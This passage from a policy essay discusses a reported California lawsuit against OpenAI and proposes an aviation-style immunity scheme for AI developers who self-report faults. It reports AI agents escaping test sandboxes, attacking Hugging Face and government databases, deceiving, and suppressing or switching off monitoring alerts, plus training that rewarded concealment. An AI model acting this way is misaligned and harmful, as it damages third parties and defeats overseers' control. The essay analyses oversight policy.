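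Part of the reason may be that the attack does not fit SB 53 well. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require a kind of harm that no one has reported. To rely on the agents' deception instead, the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The state's central claim is that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. Bonta alleges that in the weeks beforehand, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers, and that its public assurances about sandboxes and monitoring were misleading. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint also accuses OpenAI of lacking the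 continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for. If the Preparedness Framework counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, OpenAI could also be fined under that law for the same failure.

The complaint also describes attacks by OpenAI's agents on targets other than Hugging Face, including foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap between those figures matters more than the total to the claim that OpenAI misled people. Some of the undisclosed incidents could be trivial, but outsiders can't tell. Bonta says the company refused to give him the details and answered his subpoenas mostly with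 public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He is also asking for restitution, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. With two defendants, that is $5,000 per violation, so the total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. If it counts each of 80 losses of control, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counts each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Headwaters Wire says the agents took in the attack, the penalty would be $88 million. Counting each customer who relied on a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum.

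The court orders could matter more than the money. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October, and a company in a close race might well pay tens of millions of dollars to avoid a longer pause imposed by a judge.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He added that the company would keep working with Bonta's office.

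Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations during tests. But that doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own precautions. The California Attorney General's Office had also said it was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

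The case has barely started, and no court has tested the allegations. On 22 November Bonta repeated them in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced its own subpoena over the attack in August, after joining other states in a letter to OpenAI. A company that expects several states to investigate the same accident faces a larger total penalty than it would under any one statute.

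### When looking for faults becomes expensive

The lawsuit also shows why an AI company might regret investigating itself. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, as well as its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A careful developer ought to do and publish this kind of work, but a lawyer at a rival company might now advise against it.

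A simple example shows how penalties can discourage testing. Suppose a test costs $500,000, and the flaw it looks for has a 20% chance of existing. If the flaw exists and nobody finds it, it has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs the company $40 million. Skipping the test therefore has an expected cost of $800,000 (0.2 × 0.1 × $40 million). If the test always finds the flaw and fixing it is free, the company saves money by testing.

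If the company also faces a $2 million penalty whenever it finds the flaw, testing has an expected cost of $500,000 plus 0.2 × $2 million, or $900,000, so the company saves money by not testing. A regulator could change this by dropping the penalty for discovery. It could also punish an accident more heavily if the company hadn't tested for its cause. If that raised the cost of such an accident to $80 million, skipping the test would cost $1.6 million on average, and testing would be worthwhile even with the penalty.

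A company can also keep testing but write less down. Google did something like this under the threat of antitrust lawsuits. It trained staff to be careful about what they put in writing and set internal chat messages to delete after 24 hours by default. In 2024 Amit Mehta, the federal judge in one of those cases, criticised how far Google had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. That case concerned competition, not safety, but Google is also a frontier AI developer, and its lawyers would face similar incentives over a red-team log.

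Parts of SB 53 guard against this problem. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception lets a red team look for deception without creating something the company must report. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and a company may amend one later, which helps because early accounts are often wrong. But a company that reports its own fault gets no promise of leniency. The Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports to other state agencies, and SB 53 doesn't bar the attorney general from using them.

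### How pilots report to NASA

American aviation had a similar problem. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the approach in the same way. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

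The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA has the technical skill to understand them and no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker sends NASA a report, with a name and contact details so that analysts can ask questions.
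2. NASA returns the part that identifies the person, stamped with the date, as proof of the report.
3. Analysts remove other identifying details, add the report to a public database, and send out alerts about urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, the person can use the proof to avoid a fine or suspension.

The immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it, and the FAA must not have found them in violation during the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can record that a violation took place, but it doesn't impose the penalty. It can't use the report itself as evidence, except about accidents and crimes, but it can use anything it finds independently.

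The system has received more than two million reports, so people in aviation find it worth using. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better cockpit warning systems. The reports also can't measure how often a mistake happens, since people choose whether to file them.

### Which AI failures should qualify

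NASA's system mainly protects individuals, but SB 53 fines companies, so a separate FAA programme is closer to what AI developers would need. Under that programme, an airline can avoid a fine if it promptly discloses its own inadvertent violation, before the FAA learns of it, and then fixes the cause. An AI version should protect the company from penalties and also protect the employee who reported the fault from dismissal, since the company's immunity alone would do little for the employee.

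Detection still matters when companies get immunity for reporting. Suppose that reporting a fault would cost the company in the earlier example $18 million in delays and bad publicity, even without a fine. With a 44% chance of being caught, staying silent has an expected cost of $22 million, so the company reports. If fear of retaliation lowers that chance to 33.5%, the expected cost of silence falls to $16.75 million, and the company keeps quiet. Pilots have a similar reason to file reports, because the FAA may find out anyway.

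The open sandbox in Case A is a good candidate for immunity. It was unintended, it has harmed nobody, and other developers might have the same fault. The developer should get immunity if it closes the connection and sends in a report within 10 days of hearing from the contractor. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning would also fit, although Google published that mistake without needing immunity.

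In Case B, the immunity should cover the training error but not the safety report. Accidentally rewarding concealment is an honest mistake. Publishing the improved score without the finding might be one too, but not if the people who approved the report knew about the finding. Deliberately removing successful attacks from the file, as in Case C, shouldn't qualify, because immunity for deliberate acts would let a company take a shortcut and avoid the penalty by confessing later.

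Cases with real victims are more difficult. Aviation's exclusion of accidents would rule out leniency for Anthropic's break-ins, since its models entered the systems of real organisations. Yet Anthropic found the first three by searching its own records, and punishing it in full would discourage other companies from searching theirs. A fair compromise would be to make the company compensate the victims but waive any further fine. OpenAI would have a much weaker claim to leniency for the Hugging Face attack because, by its own account, it learned of the attack from the victim.

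A developer could also abuse the scheme by reporting every fault and fixing none. Aviation's limit of one waiver in five years wouldn't work well for a company that has lost control of its agents more than 80 times, because it would soon use up its waiver and then have no reason to report the rest. A better rule would waive the penalty for each new kind of fault but not for a repeat. For example, a company should face the full penalty for a second open sandbox months after it promised to check them all.

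The reports would need a recipient like NASA. The attorney general's office is a poor choice because it brings the lawsuits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is better qualified because it already tests AI models, and it doesn't fine companies. But it would struggle to keep a developer's identity secret. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, while readers of an alert about a fault in frontier model testing would have only a handful of companies to guess from. The scheme would therefore have to persuade developers to report mainly by waiving fines. It could publish the fault and its remedy but leave out any working attack.
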